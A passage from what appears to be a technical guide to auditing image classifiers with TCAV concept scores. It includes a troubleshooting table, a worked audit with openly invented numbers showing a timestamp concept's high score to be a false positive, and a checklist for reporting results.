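| High for all classes | the concept raises every logit by about the same amount | use log-probabilities or differences between logits; the scores should move towards neutral |
| Flips between 0 and 1 when the auditor relearns the vector | the sensitivity is close to zero and its sign is due to chance | compare the size of the sensitivity with that of vectors from shuffled labels |
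| Steadily high for one class | the vector also represents a co-occurring concept that the model uses | balance that concept in the example images, or use the change in activations that the edit causes as the vector |
| High only with some reference images | the concept and reference images differ in something else | use reference images that match the concept images in everything but the concept |
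| High, and editing the concept changes the probabilities in the same direction | the model uses the concept | none needed, because the explanation is right |

The choice of output is a sensible place to start, because changing it requires no new images. Several causes can occur together, so removing one may reveal another.

To find an unknown companion, the auditor can look at images that lack the concept but that the concept classifier most confidently labels as containing it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected such images for several concepts. The images for "building" suggested that the vector responded to the sky, and the images for "car" suggested that it responded to roads and buildings. Comparing a classifier's vector with a difference of averages can also help, but only with enough examples. *Probing the Probes* found that the two were almost identical with 10 examples but differed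 with 50, so agreement in a small sample means little.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A nature reserve uses a classifier to sort photographs from automatic cameras into badgers, deer and foxes. Some cameras print a timestamp in the corner. A TCAV report gives "timestamp" a score of 0.97 for "badger", and the reserve wants to know whether the classifier relies on the timestamp.

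The auditors label 400 training photographs per class. A timestamp appears in 51% of the badger, 49% of the deer and 50% of the fox photographs. The 95% interval for the difference between badgers and deer is −5 to 9 percentage points, so the timestamp is a reasonable candidate for a shared concept.

They then add a timestamp to 300 photographs and remove it from another 300, with equal numbers from each class. They decide in advance to ignore effects below 2 percentage points. The table gives the average effect of having a timestamp on all three probabilities, in percentage points:

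| Photographs of | Badger | Deer | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badgers | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Deer | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Foxes | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Painting over the timestamp changes the correct class's probability by an average of 0.4 percentage points in absolute terms, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.5. Painting over an equally large strip without a timestamp also changes it by 0.4 points. The differences between logits hardly change either, so the small effect isn't due to the model's confidence. By comparison, painting over the antlers lowers the probability of "deer" by 31 points.

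The auditors also run the simple betting test on their hand labels, using 600 pairs of photographs. The bettor's wealth never exceeds 3 for any of the three outputs. This agrees with the results of the edits but is weaker evidence, since a relationship that lets the bettor win 55% of the rounds would typically take about 600 rounds to detect.

The correct score for "timestamp" is therefore close to neutral. The auditors repeat the TCAV analysis with 20 vectors, drawing new concept and reference photographs for each. The table gives the average scores, with the range over the 20 vectors in brackets:

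| Analysis | Badger | Deer | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original photographs | 0.97 (0.92 to 1) | 0.93 (0.85 to 1) | 0.95 (0.88 to 1) |
| Log-probabilities, original photographs | 0.96 (0.90 to 1) | 0.06 (0 to 0.14) | 0.09 (0 to 0.17) |
| Log-probabilities, matched photographs | 0.57 (0 to 1) | 0.44 (0 to 1) | 0.46 (0 to 1) |

The original analysis gives high scores for all three classes, which suggests that the logits share a common component. Switching to log-probabilities completely changes the scores for deer and foxes, but all three scores remain far from 0.5 and vary little.

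To look for a companion, the auditors inspect the 50 photographs without a timestamp that lie furthest along the concept vector, and 46 of them show woodland. The example photographs with timestamps came from woodland cameras, while the reference photographs came from meadow cameras. Replacing the woodland with a meadow lowers the probability of "badger" by 14 points, so the model does use woodland. The auditors then choose new example and reference photographs so that woodland is equally common in both sets, and the average scores move close to 0.5.

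Individual vectors still give TCAV scores anywhere from 0 to 1, so the auditors compare the sizes of the sensitivities. The average size is 0.03 for both "timestamp" and vectors learned from shuffled labels. For "antlers" and the class "deer", the average is 0.80, and the TCAV score is at least 0.95 in all three analyses. Results are similar at a second layer.

The timestamp has no effect on this model above the chosen limit. The score of 0.97 was a false positive caused by the use of logits and the difference in habitat between the example photographs. The corrected analysis still detects a concept that the model needs. However, a single TCAV run doesn't reliably give a neutral score for an unused concept here, so future reports should include the size of the sensitivity.

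### What to report

Someone who reads the results of such a check needs enough detail to repeat it and to notice a favourable choice of settings. The report should state:

- the version of the model, the layers, and the output that the program differentiated
- the source of the images, the concept's rate in each class with its uncertainty, and who or what labelled the concept
- how the auditors edited the concept, what control edit they used, and the smallest effect they had decided to count
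- the average signed and absolute changes in the probabilities of all classes
- the concept and reference images, the companions the auditors looked for, and the concept classifier's accuracy on new images
- the number of relearned vectors, and whether the concept images changed as well as the reference images
- the scores for every class and layer, including those that weren't significant, with their spread and the neutral value
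- the same results for at least one concept that the model needs
- the number of statistical tests and the method for controlling false discoveries
- every repeated analysis and what changed in it, since trying enough settings will eventually produce a neutral score by chance
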